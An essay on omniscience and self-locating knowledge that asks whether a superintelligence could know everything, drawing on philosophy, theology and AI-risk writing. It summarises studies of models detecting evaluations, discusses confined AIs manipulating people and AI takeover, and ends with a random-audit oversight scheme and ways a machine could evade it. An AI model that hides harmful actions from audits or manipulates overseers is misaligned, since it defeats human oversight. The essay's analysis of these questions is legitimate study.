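This last step is not convincing by itself. Grim could agree that nobody else can have both and conclude that omniscience is impossible. Torre needs to show that Sam's kind of knowledge is the kind that matters, and his example gives a good reason to think so. Susan does not know whose hair is on fire on the other side of the party, while Sam does not seem to be missing any fact about the fire.

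Nagasawa also replies to Grim in *Divine omniscience and knowledge de se*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he relies partly on the claim that omniscience is a power to know, and so is included in omnipotence. Theists commonly hold that omnipotence does not require doing what is logically impossible, and it may be logically impossible to know Jones's *de se* truths without being Jones.

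### Omnisubjectivity

Linda Zagzebski, in *Omnisubjectivity*, thinks that knowledge like Sam's is not enough for God. She argues that an omniscient being must be able to distinguish any two conscious states of its creatures, and that this requires taking up their points of view. She calls this ability omnisubjectivity and models it on empathy.

A woman who empathises with a friend whose mother has died imagines the friend's grief, with the friend's memories and reasons, rather than how she would feel if she lost her own mother. She also knows that her feeling is a copy of her friend's. Zagzebski proposes that God has a complete and accurate copy of every conscious state of every creature, and always knows that it is a copy.

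She also argues that a copy of an emotion is an emotion, but a copy of a judgement is not a judgement. God can therefore represent "I made a mess" from the shopper's point of view without judging that God made a mess. But if her claim about emotions is right, God also feels a copy of every creature's hatred and despair, which some theists may find hard to accept.

Zagzebski concedes that her account will not satisfy those who agree with Grim that only the shopper can know the proposition expressed by "I made a mess", and who think that omniscience requires knowing it. She holds that a God who grasps the shopper's point of view still knows more than one who knows only every ordinary proposition. In later work, she concludes that God is a co-subject of every conscious state she has. This could bring God closer to sharing the shopper's "I", but she recognises that it is a form of panentheism,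 the view that the world exists in God.

According to Keller's *On Omnisubjectivity* (2025), the question of whether God is omnisubjective raises hard problems about language, mind and metaphysics, at least if there are irreducibly subjective states. If there are none, it is not clear what perfect empathy would add to complete knowledge of other facts.

### Are indexicals special?

Some philosophers deny that these cases raise any special problem. In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) use examples to argue that we can explain actions without mentioning beliefs that involve "I" or other indexicals. For example, we might say that Perry wanted Perry's sack to stop leaking and believed that it would stop if Perry straightened it, so he straightened it.

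Perry's original paper suggests the objection that this explanation seems to work only because we assume Perry believed he was Perry. If he had believed he was de Gaulle, he would have left the sack alone. But Cappelen and Dever do not need to explain every action without indexicals, because one successful example would refute the claim that action always requires indexical beliefs.

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *The Inessential Indexical* argues that Perry showed only that we cannot replace an indexical with another term in an explanation of action, which is often true of names too. Someone who wants to look at Hesperus may not look at what he calls Phosphorus. Ofra Magidor calls it a myth that *de se* attitudes need a special theory, and criticises Lewis's version in particular. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are some,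 at least in the sense he intended in 1979.

If the sceptics are right, Grim's second step loses much of its support. The difference between "I am making a mess" and "Perry is making a mess" would be like the difference between "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright", and one person can know both.

### Two copies of one program

We can replace Lewis's gods with two copies of one program, running on identical computers in Oslo and Lima. Each copy stores the same detailed description of the world at every time, with no indexicals in it. The description includes the program's own code and the fact that one copy is in Oslo and the other in Lima. So far, both copies have received exactly the same inputs. The copy in Oslo cannot reliably work out where it is:

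1. The two copies run the same program on the same description and the same inputs, so they give the same answer. (If the program uses random numbers, suppose that both copies get the same ones.)
2. If the copy in Oslo answers "I am in Oslo", so does the copy in Lima, which is wrong.
3. Adding another sentence to the description of both copies leaves them identical, so they still give the same answer.

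More general knowledge therefore does not help. The copies need different inputs, and they need to know which copy receives which input. Suppose the description states that at noon on a certain day it is snowing outside the computer in Oslo and not outside the one in Lima. If each copy receives a picture from its own camera at that time, the one that sees snow can conclude that it is in Oslo. It needs both the picture and the description to work this out.

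Lewis makes the same point about Perry's character Rudolf Lingens, who has lost his memory in the Stanford library. Lingens reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library without learning who or where he is. His reading can help him only because he can also see his surroundings and look for a description that fits them.

The copies need very little input. One yes-or-no signal can distinguish two copies, and ten can distinguish 1,024. An operator could also type "You are in Oslo" into one copy only, which would work if that copy had reason to trust the message.

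The copies need a similar signal to find out what time it is. A machine restored from a year-old backup is in Rip Van Winkle's position. It may still store "The meeting is tomorrow", and it needs a clock or recent news to find out that this is no longer true.

Copying memories does not transfer *de se* knowledge either. If the Oslo copy stores "I am in Oslo" and an engineer copies its memory to the Lima copy, the sentence is false there. The engineer could change it to "The copy that first stored this was in Oslo", which would be true in both places. The Lima copy would then have the same kind of knowledge about the Oslo copy that Sam has about Torre.

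### Tests on language models

A language model learns from text that describes many AI systems, but a description does not identify the model as the system described. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten language models could recognise their own writing. The researchers asked each model whether it had written a given text and which model had written it. The models rarely did better than chance. Only four ever named themselves as the author, and the models tended to name the GPT and Claude families instead.

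Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while the human comparison group scored 0.92.

These results are from 2025, and later models may do better. General knowledge can help with both tests, such as knowledge of how a certain model writes or what tests usually look like. To conclude "I am being tested", a model also has to recognise that the transcript it is judging is its own conversation. Two copies of one model share all their general knowledge, so even a model with perfect scores on both tests could not tell which copy it was without an input that the other copy did not receive.

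## Who says that a superintelligence would know everything?

A machine that cannot tell which of two copies it is does not know everything, but it may still know far more than any person. People who write about superintelligence do not always make clear which they have in mind. There are four different claims they might be making about such a machine:

- It would know every truth.
- It would know everything that can be known.
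- It would know everything about itself.
- It would know far more than any human.

Grim's argument about sets challenges the claim that a superintelligence would know every truth. The arguments about self-identities and the Knower challenge the claim that it would know everything knowable, and Sobel's argument challenges the claim that it would know itself completely. None of them affects the claim that it would know far more than any human. A chess program can beat every living player without playing perfect chess, and a machine could likewise surpass every expert in every subject while missing many truths.

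### How researchers define superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) gave an early definition of such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He measured the machine against people, so it only has to know far more than they do. He added that designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. This fits Grim's view that knowledge has no maximum, since each machine in the series could know more than the last without any of them knowing everything.

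The most cited definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It requires a superintelligence to be much better than humans at thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* points out that "virtually all" matters, because machines have long surpassed people in single fields such as chess. It also notes that a superintelligence could be a person with enough technological enhancement, and not just a machine. Nobody would expect such a person to know every truth.

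Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, comes closer to describing a maximum. In *Superintelligent*, he says that in every kind of thinking, a superintelligence must be either far better than all humans or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better. He needs the second option because some tasks leave no room for improvement. In tic-tac-toe, for example, even a superintelligence cannot beat a careful human, but it can play perfectly.

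If Grim is right, no machine can be optimal at knowing truths, just as nobody can be optimal at naming large numbers. But a machine could still be far better than all humans at knowing truths, so it could meet Yudkowsky's definition.

AI companies and their critics also compare machines with people. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) about an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* about AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *Hyper-intelligence*, from the engineers' association IEEE, reports that definitions typically set a threshold relative to human thinking. By all these definitions, the machine would far surpass humans, which Cantor's theorem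 does not rule out.

### What "God-like" means

Writers use much stronger language when they try to convey how important such a machine would be. Ian Hogarth (2023), an investor in AI companies, used the phrase "God-like AI" in his *Financial Times* article *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* because he thought that the usual abbreviation, AGI (artificial general intelligence), did not convey how enormous the change would be.

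In an explanation quoted by the blog Prophecy Update (2023), he described a superintelligent computer that learns by itself, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world. Understanding one's environment is much less than knowing every truth. He also warned that such an AI could be "a force beyond our control or understanding". That is a claim about the limits of human knowledge and doesn't imply that the AI is omniscient, just as a dog's inability to understand its owner doesn't make the owner omniscient.

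Hogarth ended by writing about his sister Rosemary, a doctor who died of a brain tumour in 2015. He wrote that he understood why people want to believe in a superhuman intelligence that could solve humanity's biggest problems. A machine that cured cancer would need to know a great deal about tumours, but none of the truths about infinite sets that Grim's argument concerns.

Elon Musk has used similar language. According to The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to build AI 'digital god'*, he said that Google's co-founder Larry Page had once told him he hoped to build a superintelligence, which Musk himself described as a "digital god". The Irish Times (2025) reports that Musk has also compared the unchecked acceleration of AI to creating a "digital God", and that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has spoken of AI's "godlike" capacities.

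In a podcast preview reported in IBTimes UK's *'To Optimus, We Are the Gods'* (2026), Musk also compared humans to gods in relation to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robots, and suggested that people may eventually worship AI. Engineers made the robots but don't know every truth about them, so a "god" in this sense does not have to be omniscient.

Some people seem to mean the comparison more literally. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson said in an interview that "we are creating God in the form of superintelligence", according to Mind Matters' *Podcast Guest Claims He Won’t Die, Says We’re Creating God With AI* (2025). He invited listeners to consider the characteristics people have imagined God to have. One of these is complete knowledge, so if he meant the remark literally and had that characteristic in mind, it implies that a superintelligence would know every truth.

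Anthony Levandowski, a co-founder of Google's self-driving car project, founded Way of the Future, a church devoted to AI. *Mechanical Theosis*, a religious critique by Phillips, describes Levandowski's idea that the world's connected computers, data centres and phones are the nervous system and sense organs of a being that people can influence through prayer. Such a being would know whatever its devices recorded and whatever it could work out from the records. But it might not know how many fish are in a lake that has no sensors.

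### Critics who hear a claim about God

Critics sometimes read religious beliefs into other people's statements. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that humanity is "close to building digital superintelligence" and has passed "the event horizon". The newsletter prep4survival quotes these words in discussing people who treat AI as a god, although it notes that Altman does not call himself religious. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return. The metaphor means that the change is irreversible and does not concern how much a machine would know.

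Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, said that some other people in the tech industry believe they are "creating God". Mind Matters' *High Tech Wizards Are Trying To Create a God in Their Own Image* (2024) makes the same claim, and adds that others in the industry believe humans can become godlike through technology. It cites Yuval Harari's book *Homo Deus*, which imagines humans developing into gods. Someone could hope to become godlike without expecting any machine to be omniscient.

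In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) makes a political criticism of technology "prophets" who present God-like superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. His criticism doesn't depend on anyone believing that a superintelligence would know everything, because it would apply equally to a machine that was merely very powerful.

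### Machines that know everything

The claims in fiction are bolder than those in the definitions. In Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect the computers of ninety-six billion planets and ask the new machine whether there is a God. It replies, "Yes, now there is a God", and a bolt of lightning kills the man who tries to switch it off. But the machine combines only the knowledge that the galaxies already have, which may not reveal truths that nobody has discovered.

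The final computer in Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956) comes closer to omniscience. Over trillions of years, people ask a series of ever larger computers whether the universe's decay into disorder can be reversed, and each answers that it doesn't have enough data. After the last star has died, the final computer has collected all data. It relates the data in every possible way, finds the answer and says, "Let there be light!"

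Relating the data in every possible way is much harder than collecting them, because each new piece of data doubles the number of subsets. If the computer learned a new truth about each subset, it could then relate the new truths to one another, and so on without end. Asimov gives his computer a "timeless interval" for the work, but if different sets have different truths about them, the work has no last step. The computer needs to answer only one question, though, and it may find the answer long before it has considered every combination.

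The physicist Frank Tipler proposed something similar as a scientific theory. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he argued that the universe will collapse and that intelligent life will steer the collapse so that computers can perform an infinite number of operations before the end. He called the final state the Omega Point, identified it with God and described it as omniscient. John Barrow and Tipler had already written in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) that life would by then have stored "all bits of knowledge which it is logically possible to know".

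These words cover only what can be known, which may be less than every truth. By Cantor's theorem, even an infinite store of bits could not hold a separate record for each set of those bits, so on a fine-grained view of truths it would leave out some truths about those sets. Tipler could reply that truths about arbitrary infinite sets cannot be known, which would make his claim one of restricted omniscience.

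Moreover, the store is finite at every time before the end, and there is always more for it to record. Any particular bit may be stored eventually, but the bits are never all stored before the Omega Point. The Omega Point is therefore like a number that comes after all the whole numbers, and Tipler's description of it as omniscient applies to the limit of the process, not to any stage. The theory also faces a physical objection, because astronomers found in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which makes the collapse that Tipler needs unlikely.

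### Would a self-improving machine understand itself?

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, but it does not follow that such a machine would understand itself completely. None of the definitions above includes complete self-understanding.

A program can improve itself by trial and error. Suppose a chess program copies itself, changes one setting in the copy and plays a thousand games against it. If the copy wins more games, it replaces the original, and the process starts again. The program becomes stronger without any explanation of why the changes work.

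Good himself thought that people would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought before they could design an ultraintelligent machine. Engineers have since produced very capable language models by training them on large amounts of text, though much of what happens inside the models is still unclear to both the engineers and the models. A more capable machine may well understand itself better, which would help it find improvements, but it could keep improving without understanding itself completely.

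Complete self-knowledge is a traditional attribute of God. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas held in the *Summa Theologiae* that God comprehends himself, meaning that God knows himself as fully as he can be known. He thought that God has no parts, and that in God the knower, the thing known and the act of knowing are all the same. Aquinas also thought that God knows everything that anyone could state, but without forming separate statements as people do.

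This gives Aquinas an answer to Sobel. Sobel collects the things a being knows into sets, but if God's knowledge is a single act without parts, there are no separate items to collect. Alston's proposal that God is directly aware of facts has a similar aim and faces a similar question, because God still seems to know many different things by this one act. It is hard to see how a single act without parts could be both knowledge that snow is white and knowledge that grass is green.

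Whether or not this answer works for God, it does not work for a machine, which stores its information in many separate places. Anyone who extends the idea of perfect self-knowledge from God to a superintelligence therefore omits the feature that was supposed to make it possible.

### Where the comparison comes from

Several scholars have argued that ideas about AI have religious origins. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced Western enthusiasm for technology, including AI, to medieval Christians who came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost in the Fall. In his account, they hoped humans would regain a likeness to God, including Adam's knowledge of nature.

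Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more specific argument in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both he found a troubled present, an expected new world and new bodies for the people who will live in it. These parallels concern salvation and immortality, so they explain why someone might hope to upload a mind to a computer, but they give much less reason to think that believers in superintelligence inherited the doctrine of omniscience.

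For "Blessed by the algorithm" (2020), the anthropologist Beth Singler collected posts by people who used this phrase, such as a passenger who got an empty row on a long flight. She argued that such posts draw on stories about godlike AI and can affect how people respond to real systems. The posts can have this influence even if nobody believes that the airline's booking software knows everything, and many of them may be jokes.

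The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* calls Levandowski's church and Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it, literal examples of religious belief in technology culture. But it acknowledges the objection that many people who imagine such things do so tongue in cheek, and do not think a godlike AI would be the God of the Bible.

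A prediction about AI also isn't false just because it has religious origins. If Kurzweil's predictions resemble a biblical prophecy, this may explain why people like them, but we would still need to look at the evidence about computers to judge them. Similarly, the Cantorian arguments apply to the claim that a machine will know every truth, whether the idea came from Aquinas or from a physics textbook.

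### Religious responses

Religious writers have responded more to the worship of AI than to claims about its knowledge. Giatti's *What are tech moguls saying about AI, AGI and 'creating God'* (2025) reports warnings about "new religions" and about groups that worship ChatGPT. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) is a Vatican note on AI that Pope Francis approved. It describes superintelligence only as "surpassing human intellectual capacities", so it does not attribute omniscience to AI or its developers.

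The Vatican's note calls it idolatry to replace God with something people have made. According to the note, AI may be more seductive than the idols in the Psalms, which "have mouths but do not speak", because AI at least seems to speak. The Vatican also describes AI as fallible, dependent on human work and "but a pale reflection of humanity", and concludes that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity.

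This argument does not depend on how much a machine knows. The note also quotes St Paul, who wrote that without love he would be nothing, even if he understood all mysteries and had all knowledge. On this view, even a machine that knew every truth would not be God.

The Vatican's approach may suit theists better than an appeal to Cantor. If Grim's argument proves that no machine can know every truth, it seems to prove the same about God. A theist could use it against machines only by showing that it fails for God for a reason that doesn't apply to machines, such as that God's knowledge has no parts.

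In *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (March 2026), the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican on doctrine, contrasts the dream of "becoming like gods" through technology with the Christian belief that people can share in God's life as a gift. The document also describes trying to escape human limits "in a fictitious infinity" as one way people respond to being finite.

Mares (2026) reports the commission's warning that total trust in technology could replace the "living God" with a "virtual God". People can trust a machine this much without believing that it is omniscient. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice about marriage, money and health without ever checking it treats the chatbot as infallible, even if they would admit that it can be wrong.

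Pope Leo XIV came closer to the question of knowledge in May 2026, in his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching. According to Today's Catholic (2026), he criticised a "Babel syndrome", including the pretence that everything, even "the mystery of the person", can be turned into "data and performance". If he is right, a machine could have every recorded fact about Perry and his leaking sack and still not know Perry completely.

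Grim also held that others, including God, cannot know everything Perry knows about himself. The Vatican's position is different, since *Antiqua et Nova* describes God as the one "who probes the heart". A Christian who agrees with both Leo and the Vatican's note therefore needs an account of how God can know what is in Perry's heart, such as Torre's or Zagzebski's, and a reason why a machine could not know it in the same way.

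## Would these limits make a superintelligence less powerful?

People who call AI godlike are often thinking of its power more than its knowledge. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough for an AI to achieve complete world domination. According to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, what counts as such an advantage depends on the agent's situation, so a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An AI could also cause a catastrophe without this advantage, for example by launching an attack that destroyed both humanity and itself.

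Since advantage is relative, a gap in a machine's knowledge makes it weaker only if a rival could exploit the gap.

### The truths that must be missing

For any set of truths, Grim's argument produces a missing truth about some collection of truths in that set. Suppose that a military AI stores truths about fuel, weather and the positions of submarines. The missing truth might be that every stored truth in a certain collection is true. This would not help anyone find a submarine, and if it did become useful, the AI could add it to the store. Sobel's argument, that no knower can know everything about itself, also produces only a truth about a set of things the knower already knows.

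A real machine will also not know some useful truths, but for ordinary reasons. It may not know a rival's password, for example, because nobody has told it and it has no way to work it out. Cantor's theorem does not put any particular useful truth out of reach.

People have the same Cantorian gaps, so the gaps give neither people nor a superintelligence an advantage over the other. In 1996 William McCune's theorem-proving program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. EQP lacked many truths about sets of the truths it stored, and every mathematician who had failed to find a proof had the same kind of gap.

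### A rival who does the opposite

Diagonal reasoning matters more for strategy when one agent tries to predict another. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box with a green light and a red light. When told which light it will flash, the box flashes the other one. If a superintelligence had to announce its forecast to the box, the forecast would be wrong.

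1. If it announces green, the box flashes red, and the forecast is false.
2. If it announces red, the box flashes green, and the forecast is false.
3. These are the only possible forecasts, so any forecast it announces is false.

Like the left-out set in Cantor's proof, the box's behaviour differs from each forecast on the very occasion that the forecast is about.

Knowing more about the box does not help the machine announce a correct forecast, because it may already know exactly how the box works. But the machine can still know what the box will do. If it announces green and secretly writes down red, the secret forecast is correct. Syrakos (2024) concludes in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* that the puzzle shows only the obvious point that nobody can predict an event while acting to make that prediction false.

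Because the box always does the opposite of what the machine announces, the machine can also use its announcements to control the box. To get a red light, it announces green. Its public forecasts are then all wrong, but it decides which light comes on.

This kind of control weakens when the rival has more options. If a fugitive can take any of ten roads, the machine's announcement that he will take the north road only makes him choose one of the other nine. A fugitive who realised the machine was steering him with its announcements might also stop contradicting them.

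### A rival who works out the forecast

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) imagines a rival who wants to prove a predictor wrong, knows all the information the predictor is using, and can do the same calculations. If the information implied that the rival would turn left, the rival would work this out and turn right. So the information cannot imply a correct prediction, even if the predictor keeps its prediction secret.

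In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Richardson point out a gap in this argument. The predictor and the rival each have to work out what the other will calculate. Scriven assumes that both can have enough computing power to finish, but there is no reason to believe this. If only the predictor finishes, its forecast succeeds, and if only the rival finishes, the rival avoids being predicted. People could therefore not rely on Scriven's argument against a machine with far more computing power than they had.

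Scriven also applied his argument to God. He concluded that God can know what we will do only by keeping that knowledge from us or by taking away our ability to act against predictions. He added that, under certain conditions, only monotheism is compatible with omniscience, presumably because two omniscient gods could each defy the other's forecasts.

Choosing at random is a simpler defence. If the rival picks one of *n* options with a quantum device that nobody can predict, the predictor has a 1 in *n* chance of being right. Scriven gives a Cold War example, in which an attacker chooses at random between two cities. If the defender puts all its missiles in the right city, it has a 75% chance of stopping the attack, so its overall chance is 37.5%. If the attacker chooses among five cities, this falls to 15%. However, randomness helps only when several options are about equally good. For example,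 someone who played random moves against a chess program would be unpredictable but would lose.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

People react to forecasts, though most don't set out to defy them. Suppose a traffic service forecasts that *x*% of drivers will use a certain bridge, and as a result (90 − *x*/2)% of them use it. A forecast of 90% discourages drivers, and only 45% use the bridge. A forecast of 20% encourages them, and 80% use it. If the service forecasts 60%, then 60% of drivers use the bridge and the forecast is correct.

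In the 1950s the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon proved that such a forecast exists whenever people's reactions are continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give a simple proof in *Performative Prediction*. On a square graph that plots outcomes against forecasts, a continuous curve from the left side to the right must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. This result doesn't apply to the box with two lights, because the box has no options between green and red. Scriven objected that voters may also react abruptly, for example if some of a candidate's supporters desert as soon as a poll puts that candidate above 50%.

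Sometimes more than one forecast would come true. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but if it announces that the bank is safe, the bank may survive. The forecaster can choose the outcome and be right either way. Ismael describes a pure case, in which we ask a machine what answer it is about to display. Whatever it displays is correct, so it can choose the answer whose effects it prefers.

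Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say that a forecaster can predict people well by learning what they are like or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A video service steers when it predicts that a viewer will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the viewer more likely to watch it. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), forecasters can always find forecasts that pass strict tests of accuracy even when the forecasts change the outcomes, but they may perform better by steering. A superintelligence's correct forecasts about people might therefore be evidence of its influence over them as much as of its knowledge.

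*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) also proves a trade-off between steering the world through predictions and learning from it. In the worst case, the people the forecaster observes behave as it predicted, while everyone else does the opposite.

### Two agents that model each other

Rivals also form beliefs about each other's beliefs. If Ann plays poker against Bob, she may wonder what he thinks she thinks about his cards. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006), prove that no model of two players can include every belief that each might hold about the other.

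In their models, each player has a set of possible states, and in each state a player considers some of the other player's states possible. Two definitions matter:

- Ann *believes* a claim about Bob if it holds in every state of Bob that she considers possible.
- Ann *assumes* a claim about Bob if the states of Bob that she considers possible are exactly the ones in which it holds.

An assumption therefore sums up everything that Ann believes about Bob. If the states she considers possible are exactly those in which Bob holds an ace, she assumes that he holds an ace. She also believes that he holds an ace or a king, but does not assume it, because she has ruled out the states in which he holds only a king.

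Cantor's theorem gives a simple version of the result. Suppose that Ann and Bob have three states each. Bob's states can be grouped into seven non-empty sets, and Ann assumes exactly one of these sets in each of her states, so she never assumes at least four of them. If Ann has seven states, she can cover all seven sets, but her own states then form 127 non-empty sets, and Bob can assume at most three of those. Infinitely many states do not solve the problem, because a player who has no more states than the other still has too few to assume every non-empty set of the other's states.

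This leaves open whether anybody would want to describe the missing beliefs. The main theorem shows that some of them are easy to describe. It starts from a configuration of beliefs that Brandenburger and Keisler state informally as "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong." To make this precise, let D be the claim that Ann believes that Bob rules out the state she is actually in.

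1. Suppose that in some state *x*, Ann believes that Bob assumes D. Then in every state of Bob that she considers possible, Bob considers possible exactly those states of Ann in which D holds.
2. Suppose that D holds in *x*. Then Bob considers *x* possible in all of those states. But D means that he rules *x* out in all of them. Since Ann considers at least one state of Bob possible, this is a contradiction.
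3. Suppose that D does not hold in *x*. Then Bob rules out *x* in all of those states. But that is what D means, so D does hold in *x*, which is also a contradiction.
4. So there is no such state *x*, and Ann can never believe that Bob assumes D.

Using this result, Brandenburger and Keisler prove that every model leaves out some assumption that can be stated in ordinary logic using words such as "every", "and" and "not". In *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, Abramsky and Zvesper (2010) show that the argument reduces to the diagonal argument behind Cantor's theorem and Russell's paradox. They also extend the argument to longer chains, in which Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol assumes something.

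The players can think about the missing claim, but neither can hold it as an assumption. The theorem does not imply that they must be wrong about each other. In some models each player can *believe* every possible claim about the other, and some models are complete for a language without "not". Game theorists care about the result because some of their explanations of how rational players reach a solution require a complete model.

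Brandenburger and Keisler also prove that *one* player can assume every possible claim about the other, as Ann can with her seven states. The impossibility arises only when both players must be able to do this. A superintelligence might therefore be able to assume every possible claim about a person, while the person could not do the same for the superintelligence. The theorem matters more for two superintelligences that model each other, but even then we cannot infer from it who would win. Poker programs have beaten top professionals without a complete model of what their opponents might believe.

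### Chaos

Physics limits foresight more severely than logic does. In a chaotic system, any uncertainty about the starting point grows exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023) use the weather as an example in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts. After about ten days, detailed atmospheric simulations predict the weather less accurately than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

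AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* works through a smaller case, a ball bouncing between disks. The uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown about 240 million times, so an uncertainty the width of an atom becomes a couple of centimetres, about the size of a disk. Measuring the starting position five times more precisely extends the prediction by only one bounce. Intelligence cannot remove this uncertainty, because quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can know where the ball starts and how fast it is moving.

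Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably also makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, though they acknowledge the evidence about whole brains is unsettled. If they are right, a superintelligence would find it harder to control people precisely over long periods. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) discusses stories in which a confined AI makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that only the AI foresaw. If one step in such a chain is chaotic, no intelligence could plan the whole chain.

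But an agent can often control what it cannot predict far ahead. In a comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a reader objects that expert human players have kept some games going until the software crashed or they collapsed from lack of sleep. They do not need to foresee 12 bounces, because they can catch the ball with a flipper and aim it again. The reader adds that effective agents may model only small parts of their surroundings. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, another reader argues that a capable AI would make plans that do not depend on predicting what is unpredictable. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits a superintelligence but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity and taking over.

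These replies are convincing about power, but they do not refute Heninger and Johnson's main claim that some tasks have a low ceiling on performance, even though many others leave a superintelligence ample room to do better than people.

### How much knowledge does power require?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the debate should be about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than those people.

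*AI is not normal technology* replies that evidence has refuted or will soon refute the predictions about forecasting and persuasion. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the view, which it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". It also disputes their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it the right goals.

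Narayanan and Kapoor are right to compare AI with people who have AI tools, since an AI's advantage depends on what its opponents can do. But the comparison is reassuring only if those tools are reliable and nearly as capable as the system people are trying to control. And even if there is little room to get better at forecasting elections, there may be much more room to get better at designing weapons or breaking into computers.

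Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, although nobody can say in advance exactly how. An ordinary player can be sure of losing to the best chess program without being able to predict its moves. The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows how little knowledge conquerors may need. Cortés arrived in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers and knew far less about the country than its rulers did, but his weapons, thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic mattered more.

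These examples make it plausible that a machine could be dangerous with far less than complete knowledge. They do not show how large an advantage it would need or whether it would get one. Chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, whereas a machine trying to take over the world would have to act on incomplete information and might have only one chance.

### Two mistaken inferences

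Even if a superintelligence cannot know everything, it could still be dangerous. The smallpox virus knows nothing and has killed hundreds of millions of people. Writers tend to confuse four claims about a machine's knowledge. The weakest, that it would know far more than any human, is enough to cause concern.

A superintelligent machine would not foresee everything, because no amount of intelligence would let it predict a truly random choice. People who believe otherwise might give up on controlling such a machine because they think it has already anticipated whatever they do.

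Overseers could use this by, for example, checking one in ten of a machine's actions, chosen by lottery after the machine has acted. If the machine takes 20 harmful actions, there is about an 88% chance that they check at least one. The machine cannot foresee which actions they will check, but it could disguise the harmful ones to pass a check. It could also take only one harmful action, which would escape checking nine times out of ten.
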